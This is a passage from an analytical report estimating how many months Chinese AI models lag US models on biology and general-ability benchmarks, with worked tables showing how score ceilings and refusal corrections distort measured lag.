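SecureBio's newer tests each provide only one estimate of the lag. On molecular biology, Kimi K3 was weeks behind GPT-5.6 Sol, the earliest US model known to have scored as high without a correction for refusals. On World Class Biology, the written test of rare specialist knowledge, Kimi K3 scored 47.9%. That put it at least four months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached about that level in March 2026, even with its refusals marked as wrong. The lag could be longer, since an older US model may have reached that level first.

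Refusals can change the measured lag much more than the score. On the human pathogens test, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and the earliest US model to beat that without correction was GPT-5.5, released less than two months before GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, had a refusal-corrected score that was higher still. Accepting that score would raise the lag to 13 months. It is weak evidence because it rests on fewer than ten answered questions, but it shows that strict safeguards can make US models appear to have gained the knowledge later than they did.

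SecureBio's combined biology index would be the best way to fill these gaps, but its announcement does not include an estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind US ones.

#### General ability over the same period

Estimates differ on whether the gap in general ability has been narrowing. UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that the trend afterwards depended on the tests. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year and said it had shortened. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

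By contrast, CAISI's figures suggest that the gap narrowed. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, then judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This two-month difference could easily come from a change in which US model was used as the match.

Kimi K3 then led several commentators to shorten their estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's strong coding results with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. Interconnects estimated that the gap, previously debated as six to nine months, had fallen to perhaps three to five. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as his median guess. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning developers make more progress in each one. The lag can therefore shrink in months while the difference in ability stays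 the same or grows.

Later results don't show the apparent narrowing continuing. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the newest US models in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The only relevant score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest of the Chinese models, is a doubtful 90.4% on GPQA Diamond.

### Points and months near a ceiling

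The gap in points shrank on some tests, but CAISI's formula shows why this may not mean the Chinese models were catching up. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally difficult, both countries' best models triple their odds of success every four months, and the Chinese model always performs as the US one did eight months earlier. Tripling in four months is close to the US pace on CAISI's scale between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

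| Month | Chinese model | US model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 50 | 8 months |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 40 | 8 months |
| 8 | 75% | 96% | 21 | 8 months |
| 12 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 8 months |

The gap falls from 50 points to nine in one year, although the Chinese developers are still just as many months behind. It shrinks because the US model has no more questions to get right, so its score can't rise further. Errors in the answer key would shrink the gap more, since no model can earn the points for those questions.

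Similar score gaps on GPQA also corresponded to very different lags in months. R1 was about five points behind o1 in January 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was about five points behind Grok 4 that December, but the matching rule puts R1 one month behind and DeepSeek-V3.2 eight months behind.

A ceiling also makes the lag harder to measure, because scores rise more slowly near it. If US scores on a test rise by r points a month, an error of e points in a comparison becomes an error of about e / r months. In the table, r is an estimate from two US scores on each test, and e is one standard error of the difference between two models' scores.

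| Test and period | US scores | Rise per month | Standard error | Error in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench, Nov 2024 – Apr 2025 | 14.9 to 45.1 | 6.3 points | 2.3 points | 0.4 months |
| GPQA Diamond, Aug 2025 – Apr 2026 | 86.9 to 95.5 | 1.0 point | 3.0 points | 3 months |
| WMDP biology, Jul 2024 – Apr 2025 | 85.1 to 87.7 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 4 months |
| GPQA Diamond, Apr – Oct 2026 | 95.5 to 96.3 | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 15 months |

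These figures are rough. The rise on BioLP-Bench includes a one-time gain from reasoning models, and its standard error would roughly double if mistakes cluster by laboratory technique. On the other tests, mistakes shared between models would reduce the standard errors. Even so, BioLP-Bench could have measured a lag to within a month or two in 2025, while WMDP biology could not have distinguished a three-month lag from a ten-month one.

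By the second half of 2026, GPQA Diamond was no better at measuring the lag. The April version of V4 Pro, the August version and Kimi K3.1 Pro all scored within 0.1 points of each other, and their lags of three, six and nine months differ only because they were released at different times. Counting in UK AISI's direction, from a US model's score to the first Chinese model that matches it, gives an even longer lag. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% in February 2026, and no Chinese model on record had matched it by early December, more than nine months later. Kimi K3 had come within 2.4 points, or about five questions, a gap that chance alone could explain.
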